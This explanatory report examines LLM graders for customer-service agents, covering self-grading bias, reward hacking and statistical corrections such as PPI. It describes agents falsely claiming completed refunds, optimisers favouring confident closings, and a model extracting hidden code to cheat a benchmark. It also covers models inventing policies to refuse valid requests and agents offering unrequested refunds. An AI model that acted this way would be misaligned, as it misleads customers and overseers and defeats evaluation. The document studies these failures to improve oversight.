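Evidence from service conversations is also discouraging. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench in which eight models acted as the agent. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed conversations ended with the agent claiming success. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result on their phone, only 3% of failed conversations ended that way.

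Advani then had five models grade a sample of these conversations in fresh prompts, to see whether they could tell false claims of success from real successes. None of the models had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the tool results and a description of what the agent should have achieved. Confident closing messages misled them. Removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC, but only from 0.58 to 0.64. Adding a checklist hardly changed the results.

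A simple program that counts words and short phrases did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a company sent 10% of conversations to a person for review, this program would find 72% of the false successes, while the best model grader would find 13%. Half of the program's warnings would be false alarms. It also got much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse.

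One weakness of these figures is that Advani identified false successes by looking for phrases such as "successfully" in the last message of a failed conversation. An agent that really issued a forbidden refund and truthfully said so could count as a false success. Manual checks agreed with the labels in 91.5% of 200 cases, but some of the graders' mistakes may be failures to apply a policy rather than failures to notice an invented refund. Another weakness is that several of the graders, including GPT-4o, are old.

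People can miss the same problem. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a retail case in which a customer asked the agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders. The agent reported that both changes were complete, but one order hadn't changed. A model grader gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave it 5.5. In an airline case where the rebooking was wrong but the customer was grateful, GPT-5.4, grading as an outsider, gave 1 out of 7. A newer outside grader can evidently catch some of these failures.

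### The headphone refund, graded twice

Khullar and colleagues used code, email and similar tasks, usually with a single action to rate. They didn't test conversations with many turns, so applying their findings to customer service is inference. The bias could be stronger in a service chat, which contains more of the agent's own text, or it could be weaker.

Suppose the company asks the agent in the headphone case whether it solved the problem, right after the chat ends. The agent's false promise of a refund is still in its context. So is the customer's thanks, which looks like independent confirmation even though the customer knows only what the agent said. If the bias carries over, it would raise the grades of conversations like this one more than those of other bad conversations.

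Grading in the same reply could be worse in one respect, because if the agent fills in an "issue solved" field when it makes the promise, it commits to a verdict before the customer can object.

To grade the conversation afresh, the company copies the messages, the tool log and the refund policy into a new prompt. The prompt should follow Kaddour and colleagues in asking for problems first, by telling the grader to list every action the agent claimed to have taken and find the tool result that confirms each one. The grader then has to look for a successful payment and finds an error, which makes the same model more likely to give the conversation a failing grade.

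The model might still misread an ambiguous message from the payment system, such as "request received, code 202", as it did during the chat. Given Advani's results with checklists, the company shouldn't rely on the prompt alone when a program can check for the payment directly.

A company can measure how much the format matters by having its agent handle simulated refunds and checking the results in the database. The same model then grades each conversation twice, at the end of the chat and in a fresh prompt, with the same instructions and evidence. The results might be:

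| | Passed at the end of the chat | Passed in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failed refunds | 50 | 35 |
| 100 correct refunds | 96 | 95 |

Here, grading in a fresh conversation catches 15 more failures and wrongly fails only one more correct refund, so the gain comes from better judgement and not just stricter grading. Moving the transcript to a new conversation does not catch the remaining 35 failures, but more evidence, a search for unsupported claims or another model might catch some of them.

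## Using the grader's score to improve the agent

A grader that passes conversations in which the refund failed gives the company a score that is too high. This does more damage if the company uses the score to decide how to change the agent. It might try several versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one with the highest score, keep the help articles that lead to passing conversations, or train the model on conversations the grader passed. Each method makes the agent more likely to do what the grader passes, including what it passes by mistake.

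This is a second kind of circularity. It doesn't depend on self-preference, because an agent can adapt to an outside grader's mistakes as easily as to the mistakes it makes when grading itself.

### A loop that picks the worst instructions

Suppose a grader gives too much weight to confident closing statements, as the graders in Advani's study did. It passes 95% of solved conversations and 60% of unsolved ones when the agent ends with a statement like "Your refund is complete", but only 85% of solved conversations and 20% of unsolved ones when the agent ends more cautiously.

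The agent handles 1,000 simulated refunds and solves 800. It sounds confident at the end of half its conversations, whether or not it has solved the problem. The grader passes 720 of the solved conversations and 80 of the unsolved ones, or 800 in total. Its pass rate matches the agent's true success rate of 80%, so the company has no obvious reason to distrust the grader.

Another model now reads the conversations that failed and proposes two changes. One tells the agent to end by assuring the customer that the issue is resolved. The other tells it to check the payment first and to admit it if the money hasn't gone through. A program runs all three versions on the same refunds:

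| Instructions | Problems solved | Solved and passed | Unsolved but passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 800 | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Assure the customer | 780 | 741 | 132 | 873 |
| Check the payment | 840 | 714 | 32 | 746 |

The program keeps the version with the most passes, which is the one that solves the fewest problems. The grader's false-pass rate has risen from 40% to 60%, although nobody has changed the grader. The next round starts from that version's instructions, and any proposal to bring back cautious closings will probably lose.

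Wahi (2026) reports a similar result in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, after running loops like this on agents that review contracts. The grader gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords. One optimiser, a model that rewrites prompts, picked up on this and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

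In another run, an agreement lacked its mandatory tax clauses but was mislabelled as compliant. The optimiser therefore deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so they can't show how common such failures are.

### The essay writer that marked its own essays

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task better. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can happen within a single conversation, without any training.

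The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. The same model acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge read a college application essay, rated its grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the judge rated it again. This went on for five rounds.

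The researchers started from 23 essays written by people. They varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds, which made four setups and 92 sequences of essays for each model. Three annotators from a team of 23 people with humanities backgrounds rated each essay by the same rubric. No annotator saw more than one essay from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and stayed there, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only quality that kept improving according to both.

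A separate copy of GPT-3.5 rated each essay without the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the annotators'. The model could therefore rate these essays sensibly, but didn't do so inside the loop.

The inflation depended on the history the two roles shared. When both could see the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the annotators', and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the annotators' ratings of its essays were rising by the end.

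The researchers never paired an author model with a different model as judge, so they couldn't tell how much of the inflation came from self-grading. Their results are still a reason not to have a service agent draft, mark and revise a reply in one long conversation. Marking each draft in a fresh prompt should help, but perhaps less than the separate copy's good record suggests, because the author model never saw that copy's scores. If it had revised its essays to raise those scores, the essays might have come to fit the copy's mistakes too.

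### Training the model on the score

A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in rewriting. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to the same question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over hundreds of steps, even a rare habit can become common if the grader scores it highly.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known fault in a grader and watched what happened. The small model they trained received:

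reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed layout and self-praise. Of these, self-praise is the most similar to a confident closing. In six of eight runs, the model found the feature and exploited it, and its reward kept rising while its ordinary score stalled or fell. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

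The model began exploiting a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Exploitation began at steps 68 and 116 in the two runs where the feature was slightly more common in good answers, and at steps 460 and 478 in the two where it was much rarer in good answers. Six runs are a small sample, but the pattern is worrying for customer service, where an agent that has just issued a refund naturally says so with confidence.

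Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used graders without adding any faults to them. They trained a model on medical and science questions, graded by either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had a panel of three leading models from different developers check the rubric items that the grader had newly begun to credit.

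With the weak grader, all three panel members rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. A common error was giving credit for a two-part item when the answer satisfied only one part, so a rubric should have separate items for whether the agent checked the policy and whether it explained the decision.

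Even with the strong grader, training on medical questions made the model's answers much longer and less accurate, though also more complete. Panel members who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors. A service rubric that gives credit for an apology, a reference to the policy and a list of next steps has the same weakness unless it also penalises false promises.

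An inexpensive but partial remedy, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to remove a random part of the rubric at each training step. This worked best when 30 to 50% of the items were removed. It raised scores from a stronger grader by up to 3% on one outside test and 7% on another.

### One model, three results

Agents can game tasks checked by a program too, and the result then depends on how the tester counts the gaming. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

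GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

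METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on how cheating is counted, which has nothing to do with the model's skill. A company should decide how to count cheating before it compares agents. If an agent marks tickets as solved just to pass a check on their status, those conversations should count as failures, or the company will select agents that do this.

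### Loops that improved service

The best evidence that a loop can work comes from T-Tech, whose support agent answers questions about a referral programme, such as when a bonus will arrive. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained it on 4,270 past conversations. Leaving out some adjustments, the reward was:

reward = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p is the share of the agent's factual claims that are supported by the documents and records it looked up, and c is roughly the share of the facts in a human colleague's reply that the agent also gave, counting only facts the agent could have verified. The reward is 0.65 if all the agent's claims are supported but it covers only half the facts, and 0.5 if it covers all the facts but only half its claims are supported. An unsupported claim such as "your bonus is on its way" lowers the reward, however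 confident it sounds.

The choice of reward made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded only coverage, a model grader flagged 76.7% of the agent's text answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 8.6% for the final agent.

T-Tech then assigned live conversations at random to the new agent or the old scripted bot, with about 17,500 in each group. The new agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Some of those customers may have given up, but the share who made contact again within 48 hours was lower with the new agent, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%. Human reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's.

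The test compared two whole systems, so not all of the gain is due to the training loop. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations without this training, and the trained model closed 84.4%. The loop brought a smaller model, which T-Tech could run itself, close to GPT-5.5's level.

That trial also showed that another version, which Stoianov and colleagues had trained to imitate the style of human replies, was a bad choice. A model grader they had calibrated against human labels preferred this version in 74.2% of the comparisons it decided, but the version closed only 78.6% of conversations with real customers.

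*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb improves its customer-service system using feedback from people. A model gives an employee two suggested replies. The employee chooses the better one, records whether they used it and why, rates the articles it draws on and reports any missing information. Airbnb then retrains the system on these judgements, using a model only to filter out inconsistent ones. In a pilot with 40 employees and over 5,000 cases, the system found relevant articles more often, and staff adopted 4.5% more of its suggestions. People preferred the retrained model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%.

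When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on replies that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but it cited the right articles less often. When they trained it only on the preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and citations were better than before training. These helpfulness scores came from models, and the pilot didn't measure whether customers' problems stayed solved.

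Zendesk also advertises a loop in which its product learns from resolutions, but Forrester says the company has yet to prove that the loop is autonomous. If the loop learns from the same model verdicts that determine the bill, lenient grading would inflate the buyer's bill and reinforce the agent's mistakes.

### A grader that the loop never uses

A company can score each new version with a second grader whose verdicts never influence the agent. If the first grader's scores rise and the second's don't, the agent is probably learning to score well with the first grader without improving. Mahmoud's team saw this pattern on a separate health test. With the weak grader, performance on that test peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score was still rising.

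A second grader can also show that a loop's gains don't depend on the grader that guided it. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a method for improving prompts in which one Llama model both guided the search and scored the results. When graders from other model families scored the same outputs, the method kept its lead over a rival under all of them.

Some tricks fool even graders that had no part in the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model that learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them and declare its refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1, which wasn't involved in the training, preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative writing tasks. A service agent might likewise reject a valid refund request by citing a rule that doesn't exist, and another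 grader would need the real policy to catch it.

Keeping some conversations away from the optimiser is another, weaker safeguard here. Wahi held back 19 of 100 cases, and the pass rate rose by 10.5 points on those and 11.1 on the rest, which suggests that the optimiser hadn't merely memorised its cases. But if the same grader scores both groups, a confident closing will raise the pass rate in both.

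### New human labels after every change

Human labels collected before a change describe only the old agent's conversations. In the refund example, they would still give a false-pass rate of 40% after the new instructions had raised it to 60%. People therefore have to label a fresh sample from the new agent, ideally without knowing which version they are reading. The sample size they need depends on how rare the failures are.

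The sample must also be separate from any examples used to tune the grader. Wahi tuned one on 15 sets of code files until it gave the same score as the human experts 80% of the time. On the full collection of 54 sets, most of which a model had labelled, the grader matched the labels 51.9% of the time.

Reading the conversations can reveal why a score rose. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports that Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, saw a new model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. The transcripts showed that the new model tended to limit its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. After he fixed the fault, much of the lead disappeared.

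### Results that wording can't change

An agent's confidence at the end of a chat doesn't change the payment record. A company can use such records to choose between versions of its agent, as T-Tech used live results to reject the agent with the better style. The company can also use these records to correct the grader.

An agent can still pursue a real outcome in the wrong way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned. A service agent whose refunds had earned high ratings began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. A check that the refund went through would reward this behavior. Across 40 invented cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, then-leading models took this kind of shortcut more than 60% of the time.

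The company therefore needs to measure outcomes in pairs, so that the agent gains less from improving one at the expense of the other. It can count refunds paid alongside refunds that broke the policy, and conversations closed without a human alongside customers who came back about the same problem.

The company can also add test cases that no honest agent can pass. Wahi discovered by accident that such cases are useful, when a contract agent got 47 out of 47 on a test that included one impossible case. The agent had found the answers in saved files, and it scored 68.1% without those files. For a refund agent, the company could add 20 simulated refunds in which the payment always fails, and tell the grader to pass only completed refunds. If the grader behaved as in the earlier example, it would wrongly pass about 8 of them under the current instructions and 12 under the instructions to assure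 the customer.

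## Checking and correcting a grader with human labels

A grader's reported pass rate depends on both the agent's performance and the grader's mistakes. If people label a few hundred conversations, a company can estimate those mistakes and correct the reported rate for them. A hypothetical audit shows how this works and when it fails.

### One agent, two reported rates

The agent handles 100,000 refund conversations a month and resolves 80,000 of them. An outside grader and a self-grader both score every conversation. Each passes 95% of the resolved conversations, but the outside grader passes 20% of the unresolved ones and the self-grader passes 60%.

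| | Good conversations passed | Bad conversations passed | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside grader | 76,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Self-grader | 76,000 | 12,000 | 88% |

The outside grader gets the right total only because its errors cancel out: it fails 4,000 good conversations and passes 4,000 bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader reports the right rate at only one level of true performance:

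break-even rate = false-pass / (false-pass + 1 − true-pass)

The break-even rate is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%, for the outside grader and 0.60 / 0.65, or 92%, for the self-grader. A grader overstates the agent's performance below its break-even rate and understates it above that rate.

If true resolution falls to 70%, the outside grader's score is 72.5% and the self-grader's is 84.5%. The agent now fails 10,000 more customers a month, but the self-grader's score has dropped by only 3.5 points. That is about a third of the true decline, even though the grader's error rates haven't changed. A manager therefore can't count on a lenient grader to get the trend right just because it is consistently lenient.

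### Working back to the true rate

The reported rate has two parts, the good conversations that pass and the bad ones that pass:

reported = true rate × true-pass + (1 − true rate) × false-pass

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

reported = false-pass + true rate × (true-pass − false-pass)

and therefore:

true rate = (reported − false-pass) / (true-pass − false-pass)

For the outside grader, this is (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%. For the self-grader, it is (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.28 / 0.35 = 80%. After the decline, the formula corrects both graders' figures, 72.5% and 84.5%, to 70%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

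The denominator is the gap between the two pass rates, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is also the share of any real change that shows up in the reported rate, which is 75% for the outside grader and 35% for the self-grader. A grader that passes everything has a gap of zero, so the formula can't be used.

The company has to estimate the two pass rates from conversations that people have labelled, and those estimates can go out of date. Suppose it measured the self-grader's false-pass rate at 40%, then gave the agent instructions that made it sound more confident, and the rate rose to 60%. With the old figure, the correction gives (0.88 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 87% instead of 80%, which removes less than one of the eight points of error in the uncorrected 88%.

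### How precise the result is

Suppose people label 200 conversations drawn at random from the month's 100,000, and that their labels are right. About 160 will be good and 40 bad. The company could ignore both graders and simply report the share that the reviewers passed. The 95% margin, the distance on either side of the estimate that would cover the true rate in about 95 of 100 such audits, is then:

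1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 5.5 points

If the company uses the labels to estimate the grader's error rates instead, and there are so many graded conversations that chance in the reported rate hardly matters, the formula given by Lee and colleagues reduces to:

margin = 1.96 × √[(1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/B + r² × t(1 − t)/G] / (t − f)

Here r is the true rate, f is the false-pass rate, t is the true-pass rate, and B and G are the numbers of bad and good conversations in the labelled sample. For the outside grader, the two terms under the root are 0.04 × 0.16 / 40 = 0.00016 and 0.64 × 0.0475 / 160 = 0.00019. The margin is 1.96 × √0.00035 / 0.75, or 4.9 points.

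For the self-grader, the first term rises to 0.04 × 0.24 / 40 = 0.00024, which makes little difference. The margin widens mainly because the correction divides by 0.35 instead of 0.75. It is 11.6 points, twice as wide as the margin from the same 200 labels with no grader.

The margin covers only random sampling error. In the example with the outdated false-pass rate, the company would report 87% with a margin of about 6.4 points, a range from 81% to 94% that excludes the true rate of 80%.

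Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If a grader is equally accurate on good and bad conversations, the correction never helps when that accuracy is below 85%. At 90% accuracy, it helps only when the true share of good conversations is between about 17% and 83%. A company with such a grader, whose agent resolves 90% of its conversations, would therefore do better to report the figure from human labels alone.

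They also tested real graders on pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. None of the seven models was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although stronger models like Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, where the judgements are easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Whether a grader helps a company therefore depends on how hard its conversations are to judge as well as on the model, so buying the best available model may not be enough.

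### Prediction-powered inference

The rate correction throws away something useful. The reviewers' 200 labels estimate the resolution rate directly, but the correction uses them only to learn about the grader. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

estimate = people's pass rate in the sample + (grader's pass rate on all conversations − grader's pass rate in the sample)

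The part in brackets corrects for an unlucky sample. Suppose 83% of the labelled conversations are good by chance. On average, the outside grader would then pass about 82% of the sample, compared with 80% of all conversations, which suggests the sample was too easy. PPI subtracts this two-point difference from 83% and gives about 81%. The self-grader would pass 89% of the sample and 88% of all conversations on average, so PPI makes a smaller correction and gives 82%.

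The margin of error depends on how often the reviewer and the grader disagree. Each labelled conversation scores +1 if only the grader passes it, −1 if only the reviewer does, and 0 if they agree. With the outside grader, 4% score +1 and 4% score −1, so the variance is 0.08 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.08/200) = 3.9 points. With the self-grader, 12% score +1 and 4% score −1, so the average is 0.08, the variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536, and the margin is 5.4 points.

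A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the part in brackets by a weight that is smaller for a less informative grader. The best weight is 0.75 for the outside grader and 0.53 for the self-grader. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a grader.

| Method, with 200 human labels | Margin, outside grader | Margin, self-grader | Equivalent labels, outside / self |
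|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points | 200 / 200 |
| Rate correction | ±4.9 | ±11.6 | 257 / 46 |
| PPI | ±3.9 | ±5.4 | 400 / 208 |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 | ±5.0 | 457 / 246 |

With basic prediction-powered inference (PPI), the self-grader's 100,000 verdicts improve the estimate as much as eight extra human labels would. The self-grader's leniency doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the verdicts nearly useless for this purpose.

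Lee and colleagues point out that PPI assumes the labelled sample and the graded conversations have the same share of good conversations. The rate correction doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the company keeps using last quarter's labels after true resolution falls from 80% to 70%, and the graders' error rates stay the same. On the old labelled sample, the outside grader's average matched the human one, so PPI leaves its new score of 72.5% unchanged. The self-grader's average was 8 points too high, so PPI gives 84.5 − 8 = 76.5%. The rate correction gives the correct 70% for both graders.

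If the false-pass rate changes instead, both methods give wrong estimates. In the example where it rose from 40% to 60%, PPI with the old labels gives 84% and the rate correction gives 87%, but the true figure is 80%. A company can't tell which kind of change has happened without labelling some new conversations, and it can then use those labels for PPI.

### The twice-the-data limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*, prove that often no statistical method can make human labels almost unnecessary. In those cases, adding an AI judge helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

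The proof has two steps. Suppose the scores are pass or fail, people label a random sample, and the method has to be unbiased without looking inside the conversations. Then no method is more precise than PPI++, and the most it can multiply the value of the human labels by is:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. It is 0.75 for the outside grader and 0.43 for the self-grader, which gives the gains of 2.29 and 1.23 in the table.

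The second step shows that ρ² is at most one half if the grader agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. The maximum gain is then 2, so 200 labels give at most the precision of 400, however many conversations the grader scores.

The limit doesn't apply to the audit at 80% resolution, because the outside grader agrees with people on 92% of conversations and the self-grader on 84%, both higher than the agent's success rate. Dorner and colleagues show that a looser limit does apply. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the agent, the gain can't exceed 2/ε. The outside grader errs on 8% of conversations and the agent fails on 20%, so ε is 0.4 and the limit is 5. The self-grader errs on 16%, so ε is 0.8 and the limit is 2.5. Both graders' actual gains are much lower.

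The original limit takes effect as the agent improves. If the agent resolved 95% of conversations, it would fail 5,000 customers a month. The outside grader, with the same error rates as before, would agree with people on about 94% of conversations and misjudge about 5,750. Estimating how often the grader errs would then be about as hard as estimating how often the agent fails, so the grader would save little work, and its actual gain would be only 1.5.

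Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on exam questions and chatbot comparisons. The gain stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a grader give a probability instead of a verdict increased the gain, but not beyond the limit when the model under test was at least as strong as the grader. These models are now old, but the theorem holds for any grader that meets its conditions, including a human with poor instructions.

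A newer model can also add little to human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If each side wins about half the time and the errors are evenly spread, the correlation between the model's choices and the human ones is about 0.37 and the gain is about 1.16. Adding the model's labels to 200 human labels would then give about the same precision as 231 human labels alone.

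A company can get around the limit when judging is much easier than doing the work, for example because the grader can look up the payment record. It can also do so when it has enough past labels to train a specialised grader, or when it uses a cheap agent that makes many more mistakes than a strong grader does. The first way is the most useful for refunds, because giving the grader the payment record costs less than hiring enough reviewers to double the number of labels.

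### Comparing two agents

When a company compares two versions of its agent, correcting both scores with grader error rates measured on only one version can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose both versions resolve 80% of conversations and the self-grader passes 95% of those, but it also passes 40% of the old version's failures and 60% of the new version's. The overall pass rates are then 84% and 88%, a false lead of 4 points for the new version. Correcting both with the old version's error rates gives 80% and 87%, which increases the false lead to 7 points. This happens because the correction divides the 4-point difference by 0.55, the gap between the grader's pass rates for the old version's resolved and failed conversations.

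Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma did 4.8 points better when checked against those answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

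The grader's two pass rates were 38 points apart on Qwen's answers but 9 points apart on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model identified the correct winner but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model along with the corrected scores, and making weaker claims when the gap between the two pass rates is small or differs between models. This is better than trying several methods and keeping the most favorable result.

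These checks are necessary even when a grader's agreement rate is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader which agrees with people 92% of the time can still report a rate up to 8 percentage points too high or too low. If it overstated one agent's rate by 8 points and understated another's by 8, it could reverse a true difference of almost 16 points.

### Can the model replace a reviewer?

Another approach is to test whether the model grades well enough to replace one of the reviewers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to do this with at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 randomly chosen conversations.

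With three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, it works like this:

1. Leave Ana out. For each conversation, count how many of the other two agree with Ana's verdict and how many agree with the model's.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Choose an allowance for the model being cheaper, and test whether the model's shortfall is convincingly smaller than that allowance.
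4. Repeat the comparison for Ben and Carla, and adjust for having run three tests.
5. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

Suppose the model does at least as well as Ana on 93 of 100 conversations, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 95, so the model's shortfall is 2 points. With an allowance of 10 points, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a shortfall this small would be unlikely if the true shortfall were 10 points or more. If the results for Ben and Carla are similar, the model passes.

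Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten sets of human labels. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The six models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so current ones may do better.

The basic test can pass a useless grader when failures are rare. Suppose 95 of the 100 conversations are good, the three reviewers agree on every one, and the model marks them all as good. The model scores only 5 points below each reviewer, so with an allowance of 10 points it counts as beating all three. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a service desk should use.

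Their test also works best when the same people label every conversation, which is hard to arrange when a team works shifts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) lets different people label different conversations. It repeatedly draws a random set of conversations and a few human labels for each, then replaces one label with the model's. The model passes if the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do. Around 100 conversations are often enough. Models pass in about half of the real cases, and whether they pass depends mainly on the task.

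Passing either test shows only that the model grades about as well as a reviewer who sees the same evidence. If that evidence is only the chat, both can still miss that the headphone refund failed.

### When two verdicts are both reasonable

The calculations so far assume that each conversation has one right label, but reviewers can sometimes reasonably disagree, for instance about whether correctly refusing a refund after eight months resolves the problem.

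*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how forcing reviewers to choose between pass and fail can lead a company to choose the wrong grader. Suppose 80 of 100 conversations have a clear answer and 20 could reasonably go either way, and the reviewers happen to pass all 20. One grader gets 78 of the clear cases right but fails the 20 arguable ones, so it agrees with the reviewers on 78 conversations. Another gets only 66 of the clear cases right but passes the arguable ones, so it agrees on 86. The company would choose the second grader, even though it makes 14 real mistakes and the first makes two.

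The effect can be large. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity. The usual method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for reasonable disagreement. PPI has the same problem because it treats the human label as the truth.

When more than one verdict is reasonable, reviewers should be able to mark each of them or choose a third option, "either". A company might then report that its agent clearly resolved 76% of conversations and arguably another 6%. If most of the arguable cases are ones where the agent correctly refused a request, the company can decide how to count them and write that into the rubric.

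### Choosing which conversations people label

People should label a random sample of the live agent's work, chosen before anyone looks at the grader's scores. Transcripts of human staff, or of an older agent, won't show how the grader scores the current agent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state whether their grader scored text written by models or by people.

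The sample size also has to be fixed in advance. Most versions of PPI assume that earlier results don't influence the choice of what to label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A team that keeps labeling more conversations until the score looks good breaks this assumption.

Two hundred human labels is a sensible minimum for correcting a score. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that methods of this kind became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The replacement tests need fewer labels because they answer a less demanding question.

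For refunds, the company should also wait before labelling. If the agent promises the money within five days, a reviewer who checks the payment record on day two can't tell a slow refund from a missing one.

### Blind double labelling

Two people should label each conversation without seeing each other's verdict, the grader's verdict or the agent's version. A third person settles disagreements. All three need the messages, the tool log, the refund policy and the payment record.

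This doubles the cost, but small human errors can badly distort the false-pass rate. Suppose a single reviewer wrongly fails 2% of good conversations. In the audit's sample of 200, about three good conversations are then counted with the 40 bad ones. The outside grader correctly passes nearly all of them, so its false-pass rate appears to be 26% instead of 20%. If the agent resolved 95% of conversations, the sample would contain only ten bad ones, and the same 2% error would make the rate appear to be 41%.

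Having a second person check only the conversations where the reviewer and the grader disagree saves money, but it makes the grader look better than it is. The second person can overturn a human mistake that counted against the grader, but never sees the conversations where the reviewer and the grader made the same mistake.

### Finding enough bad conversations

A random sample estimates the true-pass rate well but the false-pass rate poorly. With 40 bad conversations, the margin on the false-pass rate is about 12 points for the outside grader and 15 for the self-grader. With 200 bad conversations, the margins would be 5.5 and 6.8 points.

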